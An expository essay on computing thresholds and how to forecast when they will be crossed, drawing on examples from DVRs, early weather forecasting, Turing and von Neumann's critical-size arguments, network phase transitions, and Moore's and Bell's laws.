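# Thresholds in Computing: How New Capabilities Appear and How to Forecast Them

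## What counts as a threshold in computing

In computing, a threshold is the level of some input (speed, memory, price, the size of a model, reliability) at which a function that was impossible or useless becomes usable. The inputs mostly improve gradually, and for some of them, such as the price of storage, engineers have records going back decades. The functions appear more suddenly. For years nobody could record television on a disk at home, or beat the world chess champion with a program, and then within a short time somebody could. Forecasting a threshold means working out how much improvement a function needs and when the inputs will have improved that much.

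A digital video recorder stores television on a hard disk instead of tape. *Personal digital recorders* (Laven, 2000) reports that the price of a megabyte of hard disk halved about every 12 months through the 1990s. By the end of 2000, a £100 disk held 30 gigabytes, or about 13 hours of video. At the same rate, £100 would have bought roughly 30 megabytes in 1990, enough for less than a minute of video. Disks got steadily cheaper every year, and at some point one that a household could afford became large enough for several evenings' viewing. In March 1999 a start-up, TiVo, shipped its first recorders, which held up to 14 hours, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Television Transformed*. Their owners could pause and rewind a live broadcast while the machine went on recording, which no tape recorder could do.

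A function is something a system can be used for, such as pausing live television, rather than a measure of its parts, such as megabytes per pound. A requirement is the amount of an input that the function needs. At the data rate Laven assumed, 5 megabits per second, an hour of video takes 2.25 gigabytes, so a recorder that holds ten hours requires 22.5 gigabytes at a price people will pay. The crossing date is when the trend reaches the requirement. A complement is another technology, product or institution without which the function is of no use. TiVo's recorder needed a fresh programme guide, ideally every day, and the trend in disk prices could not be used to forecast whether homes could receive one. In *TiVo-lution*, Barton, one of the company's founders, explains that TiVo sent the guide down the telephone line because few American homes had broadband, even though most people had no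 telephone socket near the television.

### Three events under one name

People use the word "threshold" for three different events, and a method that predicts one of them may be useless for another.

In the simplest kind of threshold, a steady trend reaches a fixed requirement. A weather forecast, for example, is useful only if the computer finishes it well before the weather arrives. In 1950 a group of meteorologists made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, the first multipurpose electronic digital computer. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, so they could only just keep pace with the weather, provided the machine did not break down (Lynch 2008, *The ENIAC Forecasts*). Two years later the same calculation took five minutes on a newer machine in Princeton. Routine numerical forecasting in the United States began in May 1955 (Lynch 2004, *Richardson's Forecast*).

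Even so, the requirement was not entirely fixed. NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* reports that Lewis Fry Richardson, who worked out a forecast by hand during the First World War, calculated that keeping pace with the weather would take 64,000 human "computers". The Princeton project first planned to solve the full equations of the atmosphere, which no available machine could do. Its leader, Jule Charney, then derived simpler equations that leave out certain fast waves, so the calculation can advance in much longer time steps and needs far fewer of them. Computers crossed the threshold early partly because Charney had reduced the amount of calculation required.

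A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's own behaviour as some parameter passes a critical value. In October 1986, for example, the flow of data between two sites 400 yards apart on the early internet fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson describes investigating the collapse with a colleague and finding that the machines' own transmission software was misbehaving under load. Mathematics has cleaner cases. One is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a large number of yes-or-no variables satisfies a random list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. *Random k-SAT* describes computer experiments from the early 1990s in which almost every list had a solution when there were fewer than 4.1 conditions per variable, and almost none did above 4.3. This gap narrows as the number of variables increases.

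The weather computers got faster without any such jump, and only what they could be used for changed abruptly. In a phase transition, the measured quantity itself jumps, so a curve fitted to earlier measurements doesn't predict the jump. A forecaster needs a theory, or an experiment on a smaller system, to locate the critical value.

The remaining event is a jump in use, which comes when the necessary complements are available and the price is low enough. *Viewing Trends* (Scott, 2011) reports surveys in which 8% of American households with televisions had a digital video recorder in 2005 and 44% had one in 2011. The function had existed since 1999, but manufacturers sold only about 1.7 million recorders in its first four years, in a country with 105 million television households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mass Rollout of DVR Technology Stuck on 'Pause'* (2003). The cheapest TiVo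 still cost nearly $600 with its subscription. TiVo's chief executive, Michael Ramsay, had said in 1999 that the recorder would not reach a mass market until it was a "$100 add-on" to a cable or satellite box. He was right about the complement. Digital TV News' *DVRs Now in Over One-Third of U.S. Households* reports that the analyst behind the later surveys attributed the growth to cable, satellite and telephone companies, which were building recorders into the boxes they supplied to customers. The digital video recorder therefore arrived in 1999 or around 2010, depending on which event one means, and people need to agree on the event before they can settle whether someone predicted it correctly.

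### Calculating a crossing date

For a steady trend and a known requirement the arithmetic is short. Let P be the level of performance today, T the time it takes to double, and R the requirement. After t years performance stands at P × 2^(t/T), which equals R when

t = T × log2(R/P).

For Laven's disks, going from 30 gigabytes for £100 to 960 gigabytes is a factor of 32, or five doublings. That takes five years if capacity doubles every 12 months and seven and a half years if it doubles every 18.

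Now suppose that the forecaster has misjudged the requirement and the function really needs ten times as much. The new crossing date is T × log2(10R/P), and the difference between the two dates is T × log2(10). Both P and R have dropped out. With a doubling time of 18 months the error is 3.32 × 1.5, or about five years, whether the threshold was two years away or thirty. A faster trend shrinks the error in proportion:

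| Doubling time | Requirement wrong by a factor of 2 | by a factor of 10 | by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 19.9 years |
| 18 months | 1.5 years | 5.0 years | 14.9 years |
| 12 months | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 10.0 years |
| 6 months | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on this property in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he estimated when supercomputers would match the human brain's processing power. He wrote that a tenfold increase in his upper estimate of the power required would "merely add three to five years", which matches the 12-month and 18-month rows of the table. Grace (2015) estimated that a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar takes about four years, which implies a doubling time of a little over 14 months.

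When the doubling time T is shorter, the error in the forecast wait shrinks, but the wait shrinks in proportion, so the error stays the same as a share of the wait. If the requirement looks a thousand times above today's level and turns out to be ten thousand times above it, the wait is a third longer than expected at any doubling time. Someone who has to prepare for the event therefore gains less from a fast trend than the table suggests.

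Mistakes about the growth rate, by contrast, shift the forecast more when the threshold is farther away. Bostrom used two estimates of the speed needed to match the brain, 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The fastest machine of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, so the lower estimate was about six doublings away and the higher about sixteen. Assuming 18 months per doubling instead of 12 moves the nearer date by three years and the farther one by eight. For thresholds more than about seven doublings away, that mistake shifts the date more than a tenfold error in the required speed would at a 12-month rate.

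The formula also works only if the forecaster tracks the right input. In the early 1990s, programmers were trying to play compressed video on ordinary computers without special chips. Patel, Smith and Rowe (1993), in *Performance of a Software MPEG Video Decoder*, measured a decoder on many machines and found that the main limit was how fast data could move in and out of memory, not a heavy piece of arithmetic in the decoding, as was commonly thought. Anyone projecting processor speed alone was therefore following the wrong trend, and trends can differ widely. By Laven's figures, memory chips cost ten times as much per megabyte as hard disks in 1990 and a hundred times as much in 2000, because memory prices halved only every 18 months while disk prices fell faster.

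A forecast based on a trend also depends on the trend continuing. Laven's example was the number of internet users, which had doubled yearly for a decade and at that rate would have included every person on Earth by May 2004. Predicted limits can also be wrong. In 1998 some engineers expected magnetic disks to stop at 30 gigabits per square inch, but by 2000 research suggested that 150 was possible.

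### What a forecast has to state

Around 1999 an executive at ReplayTV, TiVo's rival, told a reporter that within five years people would watch all their television from a hard disk. By the time of a March 2003 Los Angeles Times column, the prediction had about a year left and was nowhere near true, but it was specific enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of old forecasts that reached ten years or more ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to judge and forecasters had rarely put a number on their confidence.

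A usable forecast of a threshold states the function, the test that will show it has arrived, a probability distribution over dates, and what would count as failure. Choosing the test takes the most work, since a function can pass one reasonable test and fail another. Lynch re-ran the four ENIAC forecasts and compared them with simply assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The simple assumption had a smaller average error in three of the four cases. But all four ENIAC forecasts showed skill on a score that measures how well a forecast captures the gradients that matter to meteorologists. Whether useful computer forecasting existed in 1950 therefore depends on the test, which somebody should choose before seeing the results. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends tying a test to figures that a reliable public source publishes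 regularly, thinking through the borderline cases, and naming a fall-back.

In an invented example, a forecaster in 1999 defines the video recorder's function as replaying live television from a disk at home. The test is whether 40% of American television households own a recorder, according to a named annual survey. The forecaster gives a 10% chance of this happening by the end of 2003, 50% by the end of 2008 and 90% by the end of 2015, and counts a date outside 2003 to 2015 as a miss. Actual ownership reached 44% by November 2011, so the forecast would have passed, though its middle date was somewhat early.

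A forecaster can use the calculation above to get a range of dates. If the requirement could be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, on a trend that doubles every 18 months, the date could be about five years later or earlier, before adding any doubt about the rate or the complements. Hardly anyone knows the requirement precisely enough to justify forecasting a single year.

One successful forecast is weak evidence of skill. Each forecast event either happens or doesn't, so it takes a large number of questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% estimates are accurate from one who should have said 60%. Thresholds are too rare to provide that many questions quickly.

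### Terms for the AI cases

The same scheme applies to AI, with different inputs. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model's first and usually longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Later stages train it to follow instructions or solve problems.

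Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The requirements for the weather computers, by contrast, were speeds. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, which lets researchers compare models. It can serve as the test in a forecast, but a benchmark score is not itself a function. A model may score well on programming exam questions but be of little help to a programmer, and the marking rule can make a score jump when the model has changed only slightly.

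Pretraining loss is a language model's average error at predicting the next token, and lower is better. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and at one half the loss would be about 0.69. As compute grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, much as the price of a megabyte did. But loss measures only prediction error, and nobody can tell from a loss of 1.39 whether a model can add two long numbers. Some abilities have appeared suddenly in larger models while loss kept falling smoothly, so AI forecasters usually find it harder to determine what level a capability requires than to project the trend.

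## Critical size and reliability: early theories, 1948 to 1987

Alan Turing and John von Neumann had few machines to measure when they argued that computing machines have critical levels. They worked from logic and probability, and sometimes from comparisons with physics. Some of their arguments give a figure that an engineer can check against a real component, while others only suggest that a critical level exists.

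### A machine that can run any program

In the 1930s Turing, a British mathematician, described an idealised computing machine with a finite number of internal states and a long paper tape divided into squares. A table determines what the machine does by giving, for each state and each symbol on the square in view, the next state, what to write and which way to move the tape. Turing then showed how to construct a universal machine, which can imitate all the others. Its operator writes another machine's table on the tape, and the universal machine looks up each step and carries it out.

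In lectures from December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann treated universality as a threshold. A machine below a certain complexity can never perform some operations, whatever instructions it gets. At "a very definite finite point" of complexity, a machine can do anything any other machine can do, given suitable instructions. Beyond that point, longer instructions make up for a simpler machine, and more hardware adds speed and memory but no new kinds of computation.

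The practical consequence, Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is that nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process, "considerations of speed apart". He pointed out that the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage planned in the 1830s and never finished, would have used wheels and cards and run about 100 times slower than the computer then operating at Manchester. In principle it could have done the same calculations. Strictly, a machine that can carry out any process also needs a store that can grow without limit, and the stores of the time were tiny. Turing gave the capacity of the Manchester machine's store as about 165,000 binary digits. ENIAC, with some 20,000 vacuum tubes, could hold only 20 ten-digit numbers in its fast memory.

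This threshold depends on a machine's design, and a fairly simple design can pass it. It doesn't help predict when a particular function will become practical, because that depends on speed and memory, which Turing set aside. ENIAC could calculate the weather, for example, but barely fast enough to keep up with it. Once machines are universal, any function that consists purely of calculation requires a program and some amount of speed and memory, so many later thresholds in computing occur when a steady trend reaches a fixed requirement.

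### Turing's atomic pile

In the same essay Turing discussed an objection he took from Ada Lovelace's writing on Babbage's engine, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet. Turing compared this with an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below critical size, in which a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them, and that a few are supercritical and may reply with a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

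Suppose each neutron in the pile releases k others on average. One neutron from outside then leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. That is two neutrons at k = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. At k = 1 the sum grows without limit. A small change in k therefore has a much larger effect near the critical value of 1 than far below it.

In a pile, k is a physical quantity, but Turing gave no way to count the ideas that one idea provokes in a mind or a computer program. Nobody could therefore have said how far the Manchester machine was from critical size, or whether a larger store would bring it closer. Turing knew this, and wrote that he was not offering the passage as a convincing argument. He called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

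Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9. He considered 10^7 practicable with existing techniques and saw no need for faster machines. The hard part was writing the program. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, about sixty people would need fifty years. These are rough guesses at what the game requires, but one can compare them with an actual machine.

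### Machines that build machines

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk given in September 1948, von Neumann asked whether a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms from simpler ones. Machines seem unable to do the same. If machine A builds machine B, then A must contain a full description of B and the equipment to follow it, so A ought to be the more complicated of the two. Machine tools fit this pattern.

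He resolved the conflict by imagining a machine with three components in a reservoir full of simple parts. An assembler builds whatever a set of instructions describes. A copier duplicates instructions without following them. A controller runs the assembler, then the copier, and finally puts the copied instructions into the newly built machine. If the whole machine is given the instructions that describe it, it builds a complete duplicate of itself, including the instructions. This avoids an infinite regress because the machine uses the same instructions both as a plan to follow and as an object to copy, so the description never has to contain a description of itself. If the instructions also describe some extra device, the machine builds that too, and a chance alteration in that part of the instructions passes to later copies, much as a mutation does.

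Von Neumann concluded that machines need some minimum level of complication to build others as complicated as themselves or more so. Below that level he called complication "degenerative", because machines can build only simpler ones. In his 1949 lectures he guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann's construction proves that a self-reproducing machine is possible, but it sets no minimum size because it doesn't show that a machine with fewer parts would fail. He said that the number depends on how one defines a part. An assembler made of gears and switches needs far more parts than one made of ready-built robot arms. He also admitted that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it. His guess of millions of parts is therefore much less well supported than the rest of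 his argument.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In a 1948 talk, von Neumann noted that a fast computer might perform 10^12 operations on a typical problem, and that for many of those operations a single error could spoil the whole result. A good telephone relay of the time failed about once in 10^8 or 10^9 operations. Computers therefore needed either much more reliable parts or a design that tolerated errors.

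Von Neumann (1952) addressed the second possibility in five lectures in January 1952, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He began with how errors accumulate in a memory element that holds a yes-or-no value by passing it round a loop. If each pass reverses the value with probability ε, the element's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)^s after s passes. When ε is 1 in 200, 37% of the advantage is left after 100 passes and less than 1% after 500.

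The remedy is to run three copies of the circuit and take a majority vote. Let η be the probability that any one of the three incoming signals is wrong, and assume that the errors are independent. At least two of the three are wrong with probability

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

The component that takes the vote, called a majority gate, also fails with probability ε, and when it fails it gives the opposite of the correct vote. Its output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

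η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Three such outputs can feed another gate, and so on down a long chain. The chain's reliability depends on whether the error rate shrinks or rises towards 1/2, where the signal carries no information. At η = 1/2 the formula returns 1/2 for every ε, and the slope of the curve is 1.5(1 − 2ε). Each vote therefore multiplies a signal's slight advantage over a coin toss by about this amount. The advantage grows if this factor exceeds 1, which requires 1 − 2ε > 2/3, or ε < 1/6. If ε is above 1/6, each vote reduces the advantage.

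Here is the formula applied repeatedly to signals that start out wrong 30% of the time:

| Votes taken | Error rate, gates fail 8% of the time | Error rate, gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 44.3% |

The first chain settles at 10.7% and stays there however long it gets. The second drifts to 50%. Getting just under 1/6 is not worth much, though. The error rate at which the chain settles is

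½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

which is 38% for gates that fail 16% of the time, 15% for gates that fail 10% of the time, and about 1% for gates that fail 1% of the time. No amount of voting brings it below the failure rate of the last gate.

A working computer needs even more reliable gates, because its gates also have to do logic. When a gate's three inputs are supposed to carry different signals, a single wrong input can change the result, and the errors roughly add instead of cancelling. Von Neumann found that his construction therefore works only if gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also triples the number of gates for each further step in the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps, which he did not consider excessive, would need about 2 × 10^76 gates, somewhat more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

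Von Neumann then designed a scheme that needed fewer gates, in which a bundle of N wires replaces each single wire. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and extra gates keep pushing it back towards one extreme or the other. This scheme also has a threshold, at a gate failure rate of 1.07%. For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that the chance of a malfunction falls from 2.7% with 1,000 wires per bundle to four in a million with 5,000 and under two in ten billion with 10,000. A machine of 2,500 tubes, each acting once every five microseconds, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors. Since the scheme multiplies the number of gates by 3N, the machine would need about 105 million tubes. Von Neumann called this impractical with the technology of his time, though perhaps not with some future one.

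The figure of 1/6 came entirely from algebra. Nobody had to watch a machine fail to find it. But it was not a forecast of something still to come either, since real parts had passed it long before: a relay that fails once in 10^8 operations is more than ten million times better than one that fails once in six. What the machines of 1952 lacked was the enormous number of spare parts. (In quantum computing, where theorists derived a threshold of the same kind in the 1990s, the parts started out on the wrong side.)

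Von Neumann was also interested in brains. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of nerve networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain. Von Neumann himself called it unrealistic to assume, as his calculation did, that every part has the same fixed failure rate regardless of its inputs and history. Redundancy still appeared necessary three decades later, when Gács (1986) held that reliable computation with unreliable parts must use massive parallelism, because stored information decays everywhere and the machine has to keep restoring it.

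### Sudden changes in large networks

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, predicted that large AI systems would undergo phase transitions as their connections increased. Their basic model works like Turing's atomic pile, with computing processes in place of neutrons. Each process sets off z others on average, so the total is again 1/(1 − z).

Unlike Turing, they applied this to things that can be counted. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, works through their example of a program that searches a tree of choices for one goal. Each choice leads to b others, and a rule of thumb lets through a fraction p of the wrong ones, so z = bp. When z is below 1, the search visits an average of (2 − z − p)/(2(1 − z)) positions per level of the tree, so the work grows in proportion to the depth. When z is above 1, the work grows exponentially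 with depth. In a tree 100 levels deep with ten choices at each position, the search visits fewer than 500 positions if the rule lets through 9% of wrong choices, but roughly 700,000 if it lets through 11%. A slight improvement to such a rule could therefore make an impractical search easy.

Shrager, Hogg and Huberman published the experimental test, *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, in *Science* in May 1987. They simulated spreading activation, a method that psychologists used to model memory and AI researchers used to retrieve related items. Each node in the network stands for an item. The program activates one node, activity flows along the links to its neighbours, and the most active nodes count as the most closely related to the first. At each step, a node loses a fraction γ of its activity and passes on an amount set by α, divided among its neighbours.

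Huberman and Hogg had predicted two critical values. When α/γ passes 1, activity should grow without limit instead of settling down. When the average number of links per node passes 1, it should also spread through the whole network instead of staying near its source.

Shrager and colleagues generated random networks of 100 nodes and ran 25 trials in each of four experiments. In two experiments, they held α at 0.6 and γ at 0.4 and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. Since every link has two ends, the predicted transition lay at 50 links. The share of active nodes rose gradually, as expected in so small a network, but the variation between trials, relative to the average, peaked at about 50 links. In the other two, they fixed the number of links at 20 or 70 and raised α/γ from 0.67 to 1.5. When the ratio was below 1, activity always settled, taking longer as the ratio approached 1.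 When it was above 1, activity grew until it reached the limit at which the program stopped.

Both predictions held, but the α/γ result follows directly from the simulation's own rule, which multiplies the total activity of linked nodes by 1 − γ + α at each step. This factor exceeds 1 exactly when α exceeds γ. Two linked nodes would show the same transition, so it does not depend on the system being large. The transition in the number of links does depend on size, and mathematicians already knew it from random graphs. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor describe how the largest connected group of nodes in these graphs grows very rapidly as the average number of links approaches its critical value. Also in 1987, Chover proved in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* that transitions must occur in certain infinite network models, and warned that finite versions may have no true transitions, only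 distinct changes in temporary behaviour.

The experiment also tested the equations against a simulation of those same equations, not on an AI system doing a task. Shrager and colleagues concluded that the performance of systems that learn by adding links can be expected to change abruptly. That may be right, but the change need not be an improvement. The method is meant to pick out the few items most closely related to a starting point, and activity that spreads through the whole network does not obviously help with that. Researchers still use the idea, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists criticality among the mechanisms for analysing sudden abilities in language models.

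### From a critical value to a date

An engineer of the time could have tested a machine against only some of these thresholds. For reliability, the engineer could have counted failures and compared the rate with 1/6, or with 0.73% for a full computer. Huberman and Hogg's search program could also be tested, given b and p. Anyone can check whether a design is universal, but this is a yes-or-no property, with no scale for how close a machine is to having it. Self-reproducing machines can be measured by their number of parts, but the number required was only a guess. For Turing's pile, there is neither a scale nor an estimate of the threshold.

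Predicting when a threshold will be crossed also requires a trend, which none of these arguments includes. Von Neumann's bundled machine required about 105 million tubes and ENIAC had 20,000, a gap of a little over twelve doublings. If machine size had doubled every two years, closing that gap would have taken about 25 years. But in 1948 von Neumann thought that computers would shrink to between 2,000 and 6,000 tubes over the next few years, and that they were unlikely to exceed a few tens of thousands of switching elements as long as engineers kept to the techniques of the day.

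## New kinds of computer from falling prices, 1965 to 2008

By the early 1960s, manufacturers could make several transistors together on one piece of silicon, called an integrated circuit or chip. The cost of each component began to fall at a rate that people could measure and project, but forecasters still had to work out which machines the lower costs would make possible and who would want them.

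### Moore's cheapest chip

Gordon Moore published the best-known projection while he was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers this cost because they share the same silicon and package. But a chip with more components is also more likely to contain a faulty one, and beyond some size, the wasted chips cost more than adding components saves.

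A simplified model shows where the balance lies. Suppose a chip costs C to make and package regardless of its size, and each component has a small chance d of a fault that ruins the whole chip. A chip with n components works with probability of about e^(−dn), so each component on a working chip costs

C × e^(dn) / n,

which is lowest when n = 1/d. If one component in 50 is faulty, the cheapest chip has 50 components. Halving the fault rate doubles the best size and halves the cost per component. Moore saw no physical barrier to such improvements, only engineering work.

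In 1965 Gordon Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much, and projected 65,000 for 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he got the 1975 figure by extending a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, which showed a doubling every year. Sixteen doublings from a single component in 1959 make 65,536. The trend held up well for one based on five points. In April 1975 the computer designer Gordon Bell told a conference that memory chip density had doubled every year since 1962.

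Moore also wrote that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and to personal portable communications equipment. He gave no dates and did not say what people would do with a computer at home. He thought the biggest potential lay in large systems. By the time Apple released its first products, Moore was running Intel with Andrew Grove, and Intel made the kind of chip personal computers needed. Grove recalled, in a story carried by LAist, that he could imagine only trivial uses for a personal computer. He and Moore thought it might be good for keeping recipes.

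### Why a tenfold fall in price makes a new machine

Bell, who led engineering at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), linked the price of components to the kinds of computer people could buy. Asian Scientist's *An Exemplary Engineer* (2017) dates Bell's law to 1972, and *Bell's Law for the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008) gives it in full. A computer class is a set of computers in one price range with its own programming environment, network and user interface. An industry of hardware and software companies forms around each class. The first mainframes cost $1 million or more in 1951, and DEC's PDP-8 established the minicomputer in 1965 at $18,000.

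When components get cheaper, designers can keep the price constant and offer more performance, as makers of established classes of computer usually do. They can keep the function constant and cut the price, which eventually produces a "minimal" computer that a new group of buyers can afford. Or they can build the largest machine possible, spending more than anyone has before, which raises the price of the top class.

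Bell expected a new minimal class about once a decade. At a decline of 20% a year, a price P falls to P × 0.8^t after t years, so a $100,000 machine costs about $10,700 after ten years and $1,150 after twenty. The PDP-8 cost $18,000. Twelve years after it appeared, Apple launched the Apple II, whose basic model had a similar amount of memory, at about $1,300, which is a fall of just under 20% a year.

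A tenfold cut in the price of a computer changes who can buy one, while halving the price mostly brings in more buyers of the same kind. In *The Evolution of Workstations* (1986), Nelson and Bell described seven tiers of computer, each costing and weighing ten times as much as the one below, from a $10 calculator that fits in a wallet to a $10 million supercomputer that serves a region. A department would buy a computer for about $100,000, and an office worker would buy one for about $10,000. As prices fall, technical features move down the tiers. For example, computers that handled 32 bits at a time appeared at about $1 million in 1965, $100,000 in 1972 and $10,000 in 1979.

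Those steps took seven years each, not ten, and Nelson and Bell picked the examples after the fact. The interval depends on the rate of improvement. A tenfold fall in price takes 10.3 years at 20% a year, but just over five at 36%, the rate Bell gave for semiconductor memory. His 2008 article supports the ten-year interval with a different calculation, a hundredfold increase in components per chip every decade. A new class of computer also needs displays, disks, networks and software, which improve at their own rates, so "about every ten years" describes the record more than it follows from chip prices.

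Established companies rarely build the cheaper machine. Bell (2007), in a draft of *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, argued that their existing customers gain more from higher performance than from a lower price. In his example, a computer costs one unit to buy and three to run, and delivers four units of performance, or one per unit of cost. Doubling the performance at the same price raises this ratio to 8/4, or 2. Cutting the price by a quarter at the same performance raises it only to 4/3.75, or 1.07, and even a free computer would reach only 4/3. The maker's engineers and sales staff know the existing customers and not the new ones, so they are happy to supply more performance. Bell behaved this way himself. *Some (more) Gordon Bell readings (writings!)*, a collection of extracts, quotes him as saying that in 1975 he could see that the personal computer would be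 "quite a machine", but chose to work on DEC's next minicomputer, the VAX, because it was a more fascinating engineering problem.

### How cheap machines overtake dear ones

Clayton Christensen, of Harvard Business School, gave the standard account of what happens next in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In Bell's summary, a sustaining technology improves an established product at a constant price. A disruptive technology starts cheaper and worse, so it sells to different people, but it improves faster and eventually takes the established product's customers too.

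Buyers can switch to a cheap machine long before it is as good as the expensive one. Suppose the expensive machine is 100 times faster today and doubles in speed every three years, while the cheap one doubles every 18 months. The cheap machine needs about 20 years to catch up, but a customer who needs only ten times the cheap machine's present speed can switch after five. Bell made the same point about personal computers and phones, arguing that users are likely to switch to the cheaper class once it meets their needs and is still improving.

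Higher production volume widens the price gap. Each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the unit cost by 10% to 15%, so after about ten doublings, from a thousand units to a million, a unit costs 20% to 35% as much as it did at the start. Computers built from mass-produced microprocessors displaced minicomputers around 1990 and mainframes around 1995. Of the 92 companies that had entered the minicomputer business, only IBM and Hewlett-Packard still made machines of that class in 2000.

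Knowing which technology would win did not help most people who bet on it. By Bell's count, more than 40 companies started up and went out of business between the mid-1980s and 2000 trying to link microprocessors into powerful parallel computers. Supercomputers are now built this way, but the companies could not tell from the trend when customers would have software for such machines or whose design customers would buy.

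### Memory price as the only predictor

In his January 1986 keynote address, *Toward a History of (Personal) Workstations*, Bell recalled asking with his colleague Allen Newell which single number best describes a computer. They chose memory size, which Bell compared to the size of an animal's brain. Memory limits which programs fit in a machine and how many people can share it. It also made up a roughly constant fraction of a system's price, so computers fell in price at the same rate as memory. Bell took the rate, 20% a year, from the manufacture of core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring strung on wires. He checked that the chart reproduced the prices of DEC's 1960s machines before using it in 1975 to make a forecast that anticipated the Apple II.

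Bell said the chart "stopped working as well as I wanted it to" in 1980. His figures suggest two reasons. From 1972, as semiconductor chips replaced magnetic cores, the price of memory fell by a factor of four every three years, or 37% a year, but the lines on the chart still fell at the old rate of 20%. Memory also could not remain a constant fraction of a computer's price if it got cheaper much faster than the other parts. In a 1975 talk, *Interaction Among Technology, Products and Users*, Bell estimated that the price of power supplies and packaging was falling by about 3% a year. If memory accounts for a third of a machine's cost, a tenfold fall in the price of memory alone makes the machine only 30% cheaper.

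In that talk he also described thresholds in almost the sense used here. He said that as makers move down the cost curve, they reach various thresholds and establish new machines, and that at a given price an application "is feasible or not". But he knew that price alone was not enough. He gave the example of a $10,000 home computer, sold to help with recipes, that came with a teletype and a slow paper-tape reader. He said a computer in the kitchen was useless without a substantial amount of software.

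### From the calculator to the workstation

A microprocessor is a complete processor on one chip. Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, went into a desk calculator made by the Japanese company Busicom. Calculator makers usually commissioned a special chip for each product, but Intel's engineers programmed a general-purpose chip to work as a calculator. This applied Turing's idea of a universal machine to the cheapest computers. The 4004 handled four bits at a time, which is enough for a decimal digit but awkward for text.

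Later processors could address more memory, and some could also handle larger pieces of data, so they reached the requirements of other kinds of machine:

| Year | Processor | Memory it could address | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 4 KB | Calculator |
| 1972 | Intel 8008 | 16 KB | Early, very limited small computers |
| 1977 | 6502 | 64 KB | Home computer |
| 1981 | Intel 8088 | 1 MB | IBM PC |
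| 1981 | Motorola 68000 | Up to 4 GB in principle | Workstation |

The 8008 handled eight bits at a time, enough for one character of text. Its more powerful successor, the 8080, went into the Altair, a 1975 computer kit for hobbyists. In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack began selling ready-made computers for the home and classroom. Bell reports that machines of this kind sold in the tens of millions because individuals could buy them without going through an employer.

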